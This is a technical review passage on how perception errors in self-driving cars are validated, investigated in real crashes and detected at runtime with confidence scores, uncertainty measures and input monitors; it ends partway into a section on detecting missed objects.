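Simulation can save time by concentrating on rare, dangerous situations. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van once in 10,000 hours of driving. If a car passes 30,000 independent simulated versions of this event without a collision, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one collision in 10,000 such events. The bound on collisions of this kind is then

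10⁻⁴ events an hour × 10⁻⁴ collisions per event = 10⁻⁸ collisions an hour

The 30,000 simulations therefore replace 3 × 10⁸ hours of driving, but only for this one situation. The developer has to know how often it occurs, and do the same for every other dangerous situation, including those nobody has thought of. The simulated images must also cause the same perception errors as real ones. A network may detect every computer-generated child but miss a real one in a dark coat, and the developer can discover this only by testing the network on real images.

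Companies simulate far more driving than they do on the road. According to Zhao and colleagues, the self-driving company Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads and over 10 billion in simulation by 2020. Researchers are still working out how to use such evidence. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) addresses the efficiency of validation, and *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) addresses the quality of the driving data.

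### What the standards ask for

The figure of 10⁻⁸ failures an hour also appears in ISO 26262, the main international standard for the safety of electronic systems in cars. It is the target for functions in the standard's strictest safety category, but it covers only random hardware faults, such as radiation flipping a bit in memory. A network's failure to detect a pedestrian doesn't count towards it if the hardware is working correctly. For software, ISO 26262 prescribes development and testing methods instead of a failure rate.

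ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the system isn't good enough for the situation, so it applies to in-distribution errors. To follow it, a manufacturer must identify the conditions that trigger such hazards, decide how much remaining risk is acceptable and provide evidence that the car stays within that limit. The evidence must cover unknown dangerous situations as well as known ones.

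ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance on artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It covers safety requirements for AI components, the data used to train and test them, and checks after the car is on the road. The manufacturer combines evidence from these areas into an argument that the component is safe enough for its purpose.

None of the three documents appears to set a pass mark on ImageNet, COCO, Cityscapes or any other public benchmark. A common pass mark would make little sense because the same detector may be adequate for a slow shuttle with three kinds of sensor but dangerous in a fast car with one camera. Each manufacturer must derive a perception target from the risk it accepts for the whole vehicle. In the motorway model by Oboril and colleagues, for example, a limit of one severe collision every 10 million hours allows one frame with a severe miss every two million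 hours.

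## Perception errors and safety records of vehicles on public roads

Crash investigations and recall notices describe perception errors on real roads and their consequences. They seldom describe the training data, so it is rarely possible to prove that an error was in-distribution. It is easier to establish whether the object was familiar, whether conditions were ordinary, and whether the software failed in perception, prediction (estimating where objects will go) or planning (deciding what the car does).

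### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and had working street lights. The car, a Volvo SUV running Uber's own driving software, carried a lidar unit, eight radars and eleven cameras, none of which had a reported fault.

The National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, used the car's logs to reconstruct how the software classified her:

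| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
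| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path |

The software tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian. It predicted each object's path from the object's earlier positions and a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions, so it lost the evidence that she was walking across the road. Objects classified as unknown had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary.

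Uber had not designed its software for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, but the software could still have predicted the woman's crossing from her measured speed if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

The car had enough time to stop. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and let it increase by at most 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits, a car travelling at 45 mph needs about 42 metres to stop, and the Uber car was still that far from her about 2.3 seconds before impact. The software therefore had more than three seconds after first detecting her to predict her path and start braking.

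Uber's software recognised the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact, and then it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it was worried about violent manoeuvres after false alarms. By the end of the delay, the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision, so the software sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown. It relied on the operator to intervene, but she had been looking down, with a television show streaming on her phone, until about a second before the crash. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or soften the impact.

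Uber also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement with its braking system on, assuming ideal sensors. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The system started braking only 1.4 seconds before the expected impact, but slowing the car gave her time to walk clear.

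Perception, prediction and planning all failed in Tempe. The constant switching between classes did more harm than any single wrong label. Measuring this switching requires labelled video, as does measuring long runs of misses. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes, and to brake hard even when braking can only reduce the force of a collision.

### Cases from 2024 to 2026

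At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a stationary Hyundai on a motorway in Philadelphia at 72 mph, and two people died. The Ford's BlueCruise system, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises, was on. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reports that the night was clear and dry and that the Hyundai was an ordinary car, apparently with some of its rear lights on.

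The road's shape allowed a view of at least 160 metres, although another car may have blocked that view until it swerved out of the way. The Ford's camera system never registered a threat. Its combined radar and camera system detected the Hyundai 0.4 seconds before impact, from 15 metres away, but the detection's confidence was too low for the system to request emergency braking. A car at that speed needs about 80 metres to stop, according to the stopping-distance formula in the previous section.

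This was a perception failure with a familiar object, but Ford had also limited how the car responds to stationary vehicles. Above 65 mph, its cruise control doesn't respond to any vehicle that the sensors haven't detected moving, because signs and bridges can be misidentified as stopped cars. Emergency braking has no such speed limit, but Ford told the NTSB that it didn't expect current radar and camera systems to brake for a stationary car at high speed in the dark. The NTSB named the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause of the crash. She was drunk, probably using her phone, and driving 27 mph over the limit. From September 2029, a federal standard will require most new cars to avoid hitting stationary vehicles at up to 62 mph, including at night.

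A Waymo robotaxi had a milder crash in Phoenix on 21 May 2024, when it hit a wooden utility pole in an alley while pulling over. It had no passengers, and nobody was hurt. A copy of the crash report on Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* page gives the time as 11:47 a.m. and the speed as 8 mph. Waymo recalled the software on 672 vehicles. Its notice to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, appears as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) and lists four conditions for such a collision:

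1. The pole stands within the road, and the map has no hard edge between it and the drivable surface.
2. The perception system gives the pole a low "damage score".
3. The pole is in the car's intended path.
4. No other object nearby would make the car steer clear.

The second condition is a perception failure that a benchmark would not measure. A network can label every pixel of a pole correctly while another part of the software misjudges how much harm hitting the pole would cause.

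Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled the software on 270 vehicles twice in May 2025, for different kinds of failure. In Las Vegas, an empty robotaxi collided with a passenger car. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), the software could wrongly predict with high confidence that a car creeping out of a driveway would continue into the robotaxi's lane, when it actually stopped. The robotaxi had detected the other car, so the error was in prediction.

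The second recall followed a collision in San Francisco in which an e-scooter rider hit a stopped robotaxi and fell beside it. The robotaxi then started to move, but did not touch the rider. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) attributes the risk to perception software that could, at very low speeds, stop detecting a person lying right next to the vehicle. Training sets often lack rare subtypes of familiar classes, such as a person lying against the side of a car.

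In other cases, perception worked and the car still did the wrong thing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a planning failure in Waymo cars, which detected a flooded lane on a fast road and slowed down, but might not stop. In NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), investigators found that Zoox's software had contributed to four collisions, three of them with injuries, by braking too hard. Zoox acknowledged that the software may have wrongly anticipated a crash.

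### Crash rates compared with human drivers

These cases don't show how often such failures happen, because that requires the number of crashes and the distance driven. The peer-reviewed 2025 study *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, compared 56.7 million miles driven by Waymo cars without a human driver with state records of human mileage and police-reported crashes. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports the main results as 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, 96% fewer intersection crashes and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes.

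The size of the reduction depends on which crashes are counted. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier comparison by Kusano's team, covering 7.1 million miles, in which Waymo's rate was 80% lower for crashes with any reported injury and 55% lower for all police-reported crashes.

Waymo has an obvious interest in these results, so independent work is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, examined crash reports from 2021 to 2024. Companies have to report minor incidents that most people never would, so the researchers read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Only 22% of 736 crashes passed this test. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives these results for about 50 million driverless miles, against 222 billion miles by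 human drivers in the same places and years:

| Crashes per mile | Waymo compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 68% lower |
| Injury crashes | 81% lower |
| Single-vehicle crashes | 85% lower |
| All police-reportable crashes, Phoenix | 76% lower |
| All police-reportable crashes, Los Angeles | 71% lower |
| All police-reportable crashes, San Francisco | 35% lower |
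| All police-reportable crashes, Austin | 4% higher |

The overall figure is based on 64 Waymo crashes, compared with about 200 expected at the human rate. Allowing for chance alone, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 59% to 75%, and the researchers' judgements about what people would report add more uncertainty. The Austin sample is too small to be very informative.

Crash types give some indirect evidence about perception, because a car that fails to detect what is in front of it will run into it. The abstract of *Rise of the machines* reports that Waymo cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. The larger reduction is therefore in crashes that depend mostly on what the car itself detects and does.

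Many human drivers have old cars without modern safety features, which could make Waymo look safer by comparison. An analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles therefore also compared Waymo with drivers of the newest cars with driver assistance. As *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises it, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than these drivers and 92% fewer than drivers in general.

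Waymo's own count has since passed 220 million miles. EVwire reports that up to March 2026, Waymo's cars had 45 fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than the human benchmark, a 94% reduction, which implies about three such crashes instead of 48. Deaths are still too rare to compare, because human drivers at the national average would cause only two or three over that distance.

All these results come from one company's cars, in the cities and conditions where it chose to operate. They cannot be applied to driver-assistance systems such as BlueCruise, which use different sensors and depend on the driver's attention.

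### How imperfect perception can go with few crashes

In the IIHS data, Waymo had one police-reportable crash per 780,000 miles. At an assumed average of 20 mph, that distance takes 39,000 hours, and a camera recording 30 frames a second would capture about 4.2 billion frames. If perception made an error in one frame in 10,000, there would be about 420,000 frames with errors for every crash.

As described in the previous section, distance, tracking and other sensors make most faulty frames harmless. Other road users also often get out of the way.

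The pole crash shows how many things have to go wrong together. If each of the other three conditions held independently in one encounter in ten, a pole with a low damage score would lead to a collision in only one encounter in 1,000.

The same margin also keeps testers from noticing errors. *The Waymo Utility Pole Crash* (2024), a post on a safety blog, suggests that reviews, simulation and road tests missed the low score because the car could probably drive down the middle of the alley without trouble, and the score mattered only when it pulled over. A car can pass thousands of misjudged poles without hitting one if it never plans a path through them.

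A car can also crash less often than human drivers and still make serious perception errors, because people speed, drink and look at their phones. The IIHS figures imply about 4 crashes per million miles for human drivers and 1.3 for Waymo. A car that avoided 90% of the human crashes would still have 0.4 per million miles, and it could reach 1.3 by adding 0.9 from perception errors that no attentive person would make. Waymo's low rate of rear-ending other vehicles makes such a large share unlikely, but its overall crash rate doesn't rule it out.

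### What the public record leaves out

Companies rarely publish how often their perception systems make mistakes, so outsiders can't calculate what share of errors leads to a crash. Recall notices are also short. In its notice about the pole, Waymo gave no cause in the field for it. Another Waymo notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), covers cars that drove into motorway construction zones. Waymo attributes this to wrong priorities "and/or" a failure to recognise the zone, so it is unclear whether planning or perception was at fault.

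Crash investigators depend on what the car recorded. Uber's logs covered the whole trip, but the Ford in Philadelphia stored only two seconds of data on the vehicles it detected. Eight days earlier, another Ford using BlueCruise had also hit a stationary car at night, killing a driver in San Antonio. That Ford recorded even less, so the NTSB could determine only that the system had failed to detect and respond to the car. No federal rule required either Ford to keep such data.

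Reporting rules also make comparisons difficult. People leave about half of all crashes unreported, according to the IIHS, whereas until 2025 a robotaxi company had to report even a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. Companies don't have to disclose their mileage, and only Waymo does, so nobody outside Zoox can calculate a crash rate for its robotaxis. The IIHS researchers read every crash description, which they consider unsustainable as fleets grow.

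Crash rates don't include near misses or traffic violations, so a car can drive past a stopped school bus many times without changing its crash rate, as long as it doesn't hit a child. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because cars that had stopped for a school bus could set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing. *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the violations continued after the update and that NHTSA is investigating. *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that later in November Waymo issued two more recalls, over closed motorway lanes and manual traffic control.

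Uber's crash record before Tempe also gave little warning. Its cars had driven the test route about 50,000 times. From September 2016, they had been in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of those another vehicle had hit the Uber. The Uber hit something in only two, a bent bollard in one and a parked car in the other, after the operator swerved. On many of the trips along the test route, the software had presumably discarded the history of reclassified objects when nobody was in the car's path.

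## Detecting errors from the model's own outputs

A runtime monitor has to catch perception errors while the car is driving, without knowing the right answer. The simplest monitor uses the confidence score that the network already attaches to each prediction. If the score is above a threshold, the system uses the prediction. Otherwise it discards the prediction and uses a fallback, such as another sensor, a lower speed or a human driver.

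### Coverage and selective risk

A classifier first computes a raw score z for each class. The softmax function then turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p(y | x) = e^(z of class y) / the sum of e^z over all classes

The network predicts the class with the largest number, and that number is its confidence. When a network may abstain on images with low confidence, researchers speak of selective prediction and describe the result with two quantities:

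coverage = accepted predictions / all predictions

selective risk = wrong accepted predictions / accepted predictions

Raising the confidence threshold below which a model declines to classify an image lowers coverage, the share of images it classifies, and usually lowers risk, the error rate on those images. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) measured this trade-off on ImageNet for ResNet-50, which gets roughly a quarter of the images wrong if it classifies all of them.

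| Target for the risk | Coverage | Selective risk | Answers per 1,000 images | Wrong answers among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 96.1% | 24.5% | 961 | 236 |
| 20% | 86.8% | 19.6% | 868 | 170 |
| 15% | 76.8% | 14.8% | 768 | 113 |
| 10% | 65.0% | 9.9% | 650 | 64 |
| 5% | 48.8% | 4.7% | 488 | 23 |
| 2% | 25.9% | 1.6% | 259 | 4 |

As the target gets stricter, the network loses more right answers for each error it avoids. Moving from the 25% target to the 10% target removes about 170 wrong answers per 1,000 images and loses about 140 right ones. Moving on to the 2% target removes only 60 more wrong answers and loses about 330 more right ones, or more than five for each error. At the 2% target, the network gives no answer for three out of four images.

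### Choosing a threshold with a guaranteed risk

If a developer picks the lowest threshold at which the risk on some labelled images meets the target, the risk on new images may still exceed it, because the labelled images may have been unusually easy by chance. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method accounts for this possibility. It needs a trained network, a target risk, a small allowed probability δ that the guarantee fails, and m labelled images not used for training.

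1. Sort the m images by confidence and try a threshold in the middle of the list.
2. Count the accepted images n and the errors k among them.
3. Find the upper bound b on the true selective risk. This is the error rate at which a sample of n images would contain k errors or fewer with a probability of only δ′:

   the sum over j = 0 to k of C(n, j) × b^j × (1 − b)^(n − j) = δ′

4. If b is below the target, try a lower threshold to accept more images. Otherwise try a higher one. Each step halves the range that remains, so the search takes about log₂ m steps.

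Each threshold tried is another chance to be misled by a lucky sample, so δ′ is δ divided by the number of steps. In the experiments, δ was 0.001. The thresholds were set on half of ImageNet's validation images and tested on the other half, where the selective risk stayed below the bound every time.

If the accepted images contain no errors, the equation in step 3 becomes (1 − b)ⁿ = δ′, which is the equation behind the rule of three. With 25,000 images and 15 steps, the bound is about 9.6 / n. At 26% coverage, n is about 6,500, so even with no errors, the guarantee is only that the risk is at most about 0.15%. Guaranteeing at most one error per million accepted images would take about 10 million accepted images without an error.

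The guarantee also requires the labelled images and the future ones to be independent draws from the same distribution. Successive video frames are not independent, and a change of weather or camera changes the distribution. In *A Critical Synthesis*, the basic Cityscapes network has an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 1.0 points on ordinary images and 5.1 points on images with synthetic rain. A threshold set in dry weather may therefore correspond to a different risk in the rain.

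Even when the condition holds, the guarantee covers only the average risk over all accepted images, so the risk for a small group, such as images of wheelchair users, can be much higher.

### How well confidence ranks errors

A confidence threshold works well only if wrong predictions tend to have lower confidence than right ones. Researchers measure this with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 50% is no better than chance, and 100% means some threshold separates all the wrong predictions from the right ones.

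*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) established softmax confidence as the standard baseline for detecting errors from a model's own outputs. Confidence separated correct from incorrect predictions with an AUROC of 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100. But the incorrect predictions still had an average confidence of 80% and 66%, respectively, so the scores were misleading as probabilities even though they ranked the predictions well.

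Ranking and calibration are separate properties. The usual measure of calibration, the expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

calibration error = the sum over groups of (share of predictions in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

*What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) compares two imaginary models that predict share prices. Model A is right 95% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.95. Model B is right 40% of the time and reports 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. A's calibration error is zero, but because its confidence never changes, it can't be used to tell mistakes from correct predictions. B's calibration error is high, at 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.40, but rejecting predictions with confidence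 below 0.5 removes all its errors. A monitor that only accepts or rejects predictions needs correct predictions to have higher confidence than wrong ones, while a planner that weighs the harm of missing a pedestrian against that of braking needlessly also needs good calibration.

The same study tested 523 ImageNet classifiers. The best at ranking errors, a vision transformer called ViT-L/16-384, had an AUROC of 88.5%, so it misranked about one in nine pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. One vision transformer could classify 47% of the images with 99% accuracy, or 80% with 95% accuracy. EfficientNet-V2-XL could not reach 95% accuracy at any coverage (the share of images a model answers), because too many of its most confident answers were wrong. ViT-B/32-SAM was less accurate overall but exceeded 95% accuracy at every coverage below 50%, so a developer who chose between these two by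 overall accuracy would get the one that is worse at detecting its own errors.

Distillation, in which a network learns to imitate another network's outputs, improved both ranking and calibration more than any other training method tested. Across all the classifiers, calibration had almost no correlation with size or accuracy. Within a single family of networks the correlation was often strong, but it was positive in some families and negative in others.

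Temperature scaling, a simple correction after training, also helped most networks. It divides the raw scores by a constant, the temperature T, before the softmax step. Developers choose T on labelled images to improve calibration, and the predicted classes stay the same. Galil and colleagues found that it usually improves the ranking too. Using the same T for every image can still change their order. For example, one image might have softmax values of 0.50 for the top class, 0.49 for the runner-up and 0.01 for a third class, while another has 0.40 for the top class and 0.01 for each of 60 others. A temperature of 0.5 squares all these numbers and rescales them to add up to 1. The first image's confidence becomes 0.51 and the second's 0.96, so the image with two close classes now ranks as the less certain one. Among networks with a temperature above 1, the ranking got worse more often than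 it improved.

More elaborate confidence scores have a mixed record. Monte Carlo dropout runs the network many times with random parts switched off and measures how much the answers vary. In Galil and colleagues' tests, it was worse at ranking errors than the plain softmax score, even with 30 runs per image. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) compared scores from four largely separate research fields and found that the softmax score performed best overall. The test images included small CIFAR pictures, wildlife photographs and tissue samples, so the result isn't specific to ImageNet.

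Jaeger and colleagues also explain how a newer method can look better than it is. Some methods change how the network trains, which changes the images it gets wrong. If a method adds errors that are easy to spot, its AUROC goes up even though the network is worse. They therefore recommend averaging the selective risk over all coverages, which penalises the extra errors. But model A would still score better than model B on this average, by 0.05 to 0.23, although B makes no mistakes at a coverage of 40%. For a monitor with a known purpose, the selective risk at the coverage the system needs is more informative than either AUROC or the average.

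Similar ImageNet comparisons of the largest pretrained networks of 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. Recent results for large pretrained networks are for segmentation and box prediction instead.

### Why spotting unfamiliar input is a different task

Many monitors check whether an input resembles the training data instead of how confident the network is. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues against judging monitors by how well they detect unfamiliar inputs, and tests how much the difference between this and detecting errors matters. The paper, which shares two researchers with the survey of safety monitors, defines a network's scope as the set of inputs on which it is right. A perfect error monitor would reject every input outside that scope, while a perfect out-of-distribution detector would reject every input unlike the training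 data.

The line between images that are like the training data and images that are unlike it is partly arbitrary. When Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 images in steps, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%, but no step clearly marks where the images become unlike the training data. By contrast, it is easy to check whether the network's answer is right when the images are labelled.

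The researchers then simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector by giving it the true origin of every image. They tested two networks on three sets of small images, pairing each set with nine kinds of unfamiliar input, for 54 tests in all. In the tests with new kinds of objects, the detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors. It missed more when the unfamiliar images were blurred, brightened or deliberately manipulated.

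Even the 7% depends on how many unfamiliar images the test contains. Take a network that gets 5% of familiar images wrong and, inevitably, every image of an unknown class. If half the images show unknown classes, a perfect detector catches 95% of all errors. If one image in 1,000 does, it catches

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 2%

Everyday driving is presumably closer to the second case, so most errors would be on familiar input.

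Six real monitors also ranked differently when judged by how well they spotted unfamiliar images than when judged by the errors they caught. One of them, Outside-the-Box, records the range of the network's internal values on the training images and rejects any image whose values fall outside it. It caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at spotting unfamiliar images. When Guérin and colleagues left out the training images that the network got wrong, a simplified version caught 77% of errors instead of 75%, with the share of false alarms almost unchanged.

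Input monitors have since become much better at their own task of recognizing unusual images. In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) use a large pretrained network to turn each street image into a list of numbers. A second model learns how these numbers are distributed over the Cityscapes training images and scores how typical each new image is. With the best combination of the two models, a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary Cityscapes images also accepts 16% of real photographs with unexpected obstacles on the road, 2% of images with artificially inserted objects and none of those with dense synthetic fog. In a preprint of the study, Keser and colleagues report that such a threshold accepts almost none of the street scenes from India.

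They then tested whether the score predicts mistakes. A segmentation network trained on Cityscapes scored 43.6 mIoU on the Indian images. It scored 46.9 on the half most similar to the training images and 49.4 on the most similar quarter. Two other networks improved by 4 to 5 points on that quarter. The monitor therefore flags some images that are likely to cause errors, but a system that kept only the most similar quarter would still be far less accurate than on German streets.

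This test provides little evidence about in-distribution errors, because all the images came from another country. At the threshold above, the monitor would flag 5% of ordinary Cityscapes images. To catch half of the network's errors on ordinary images, the flagged ones would need to contain ten times the average number of errors per image. The monitor also takes no input from the network it protects. This is useful when a supplier keeps the network's internals secret, but two networks with different weaknesses get identical warnings.

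### Uncertainty in segmentation

A segmentation network produces a softmax distribution for every pixel. The usual measure of a pixel's uncertainty is the entropy of that distribution:

entropy = − the sum over classes of p(y | x) × ln p(y | x)

The entropy at a pixel is 0.06 if the network gives "road" a probability of 0.99 and "person" 0.01, and 0.69 if it gives each of them 0.5. A map of these values shows bright lines along every outline, because the exact position of a border is nearly always uncertain. Thresholding the entropy of single pixels would therefore flag mostly harmless border errors.

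MetaSeg, from the Wuppertal group that also studied missed pedestrians on Cityscapes, rates whole segments instead. It computes features for each connected patch of pixels with the same predicted class, such as average entropy, the average gap between the two most probable classes, and size. It treats the interior and the border separately, because a small segment is mostly border and would otherwise look doubtful even when correct. A simple regression model, fitted on labelled images, estimates the segment's IoU with the reference label. A similar model estimates the probability that the segment overlaps no real object of its class.

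A system could use such estimates to ignore a phantom pedestrian while keeping a real one with a blurry outline. *MetaFusion* uses the same approach to filter out false alarms, and Rottmann and Reese use it to search for label errors. The approach can rate only segments that the network has predicted, so if the network labels a pedestrian as road, there is no "person" segment to rate.

*A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation* compares several ways of estimating uncertainty, using a network built on SAM2, a large pretrained model from Meta. A pixel counts as uncertain if its entropy is above the median for that image. The table shows results on ordinary Cityscapes images.

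| Source of the uncertainty estimate | Wrong predictions flagged | Accuracy of unflagged predictions | mIoU | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary run | 76.2% | 92.6% | 76.6 | 59 ms |
| Flipped and rescaled copies of the image | 81.3% | 94.3% | 76.8 | 203 ms |
| Monte Carlo dropout, ten runs | 80.2% | 93.5% | 76.1 | 656 ms |
| Sub-ensemble: ten output stages on one shared network | 91.7% | 96.9% | 74.4 | 315 ms |
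| Evidential learning: the network also learns to output its uncertainty | 51.1% | 84.4% | 70.8 | 73 ms |

A median threshold always flags half of the image, even if every pixel is right. Flagging half of the pixels at random would therefore catch about 50% of the errors, and evidential learning catches only slightly more. The sub-ensemble catches far more, because its ten output stages start from different random values and tend to disagree where the image is hard to interpret. But it takes 315 milliseconds on a powerful data-centre chip, compared with 59 milliseconds for a single run. A car at 50 km/h travels 4.4 metres in the longer time and 0.8 metres in the shorter.

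The percentages are hard to convert into a rate of missed errors. Half of the predictions are unflagged and 7.4% of those are wrong, and they contain the 23.8% of errors that the single run fails to flag. The overall error rate must then be

0.5 × (1 − 0.926) / (1 − 0.762) ≈ 15.5%

This seems too high for a network with an mIoU of 76.6, since such networks label large classes like road almost perfectly. The study excludes void pixels from training but doesn't specify whether they count in these two metrics. If they do, every void pixel counts as an error, and many are probably easy to flag because they show things outside the 19 classes. The share of real mistakes flagged could then be lower than 76%. The metrics might also score small patches rather than single pixels. The table is therefore better evidence of which method ranks errors best than of how many errors a monitor in a car would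 catch.

### Boxes around the wrong object

Some vision-language models, which process both images and text, can find an object from a description such as "the man on the left" and write the coordinates of a box around it as text. The probability that the model assigns to those digits can be used as a confidence score, but it distinguishes right boxes from wrong ones poorly. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection of wrong-object boxes*, tested six models on 1,200 descriptions of objects in COCO photographs. The average digit probability had an AUROC of only 61% to 67%.

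The study concentrates on boxes whose overlap with the described object is less than 0.1, which made up 28% to 48% of errors, depending on the model. Nearly three quarters of these boxes fitted another labelled object in the picture. A robot that has to grasp a particular cup may succeed with a loose box around that cup, but not with a box that perfectly fits a different one.

The proposed detector applies a simple linear formula to the model's internal state just before the model starts to write, and predicts which box it will write. The formula is fitted to the model's own earlier answers, without knowing the correct ones. If the predicted and written boxes overlap very little, the answer is suspect. The check adds 0% to 13% to the running time on the three models timed. Cui and colleagues combine it with a second formula that estimates whether the box would change if the model answered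 again or were given a slightly shifted image.

Suppose a person can review the most suspicious fifth of the answers. On average over the six models, the review would then catch this share of the wrong-object boxes:

| Score used to choose the answers | Wrong-object boxes caught |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 20.0% |
| Probability of the digits | 30.9% |
| Second formula alone | 50.5% |
| Both formulas combined | 60.7% |

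Adding the first formula to the second raises the share of all errors caught only from 51.8% to 52.4%. The combination finds more boxes on the wrong object but fewer that are just the wrong size. Cui and colleagues estimate that this is worthwhile if a wrong-object box is at least about 0.86 times as harmful as another error. Some of the errors may not be real. On related test sets that other researchers had rechecked, about a third of the apparent wrong-object errors involved faulty labels.

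The first formula is also imprecise. Its typical error is 7% to 8% of the image's side, so it helps only with objects at least about twice that wide. The 40-pixel-tall pedestrian from the Cityscapes example is about a tenth of that size. On a set of images with many small objects, adding the formula made detection worse for the small ones. Cui and colleagues also set a threshold meant to guarantee a risk of at most 8% on one collection of images. For two of the models, the guarantee failed on images from a different collection, as expected when the two collections don't share a distribution.

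### Confident errors

The best ImageNet result above, 99% accuracy at 47% coverage, still means accepting 470 wrong answers per 100,000 images. To reject a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.99, a developer has to raise the threshold above 0.99, which also rejects every right answer with the same confidence or less.

Better calibration doesn't solve this problem. If a perfectly calibrated network reports a confidence of 0.999 on every frame, one frame in 1,000 is wrong. At 30 frames a second, that is 108 wrong frames an hour, all with the same confidence as the correct ones. A developer can use calibrated confidence scores to estimate how common such errors are, but not to find the frames that contain them.

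Some causes of in-distribution error can also make a model highly confident. These include misleading cues, as with the cluttered dishes labelled "dishwasher", and systematic label errors. The held-out labels often share those label errors, so a model that confidently repeats them can even have a lower measured selective risk.

Faulty labels can also make confident errors look more common than they are, as happened with Mask R-CNN's false alarms on COCO. A person should therefore inspect the most confident "errors" on a test set before anyone designs a monitor for them.

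Asking a model the same question again can expose unstable answers, but it misses mistakes the model repeats. In a further test by Cui and colleagues, four vision-language models each answered seven more times, with changes such as a shifted image, added noise or a newly sampled answer. Depending on the model, 21% to 48% of the wrong boxes stayed in roughly the same place every time. Among answers that stayed the same, the detector based on internal states still separated correct from wrong fairly well, with an AUROC of 75% to 87%, so a model's internal states can reveal some mistakes that its repeated answers don't.

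But a model's internal states come from the same image and training as its answer. If a dark coat makes a pedestrian indistinguishable from the road in the camera image, no score computed from that image can reliably reveal the error, though a lidar pulse may still bounce off the coat. A confidence threshold also fails when the detector reports no box for the pedestrian, because there is no score to compare with it.

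## Independent checks, alarms and the cost of false alarms

A missed pedestrian has no confidence score to check, and the scores of the other boxes don't help. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, tested this with the lidar detector CenterPoint on 6,019 frames from nuScenes, a driving dataset. In 15% of frames, the detector missed at least one road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide in front of the car. When they used a low value for the highest score in a frame as a warning of a miss, the AUROC was 44%, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. This is probably because frames with a miss tend to contain more objects, so at least one of them usually gets a high score.

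### Predicting that something is missing

*Did You Miss the Sign?* (2019) describes a traffic-sign detector whose internal values are usually still raised where it has missed a sign. A second classifier checks for a sign wherever these values are raised but the detector reported nothing, so each alarm includes the location of the suspected miss.

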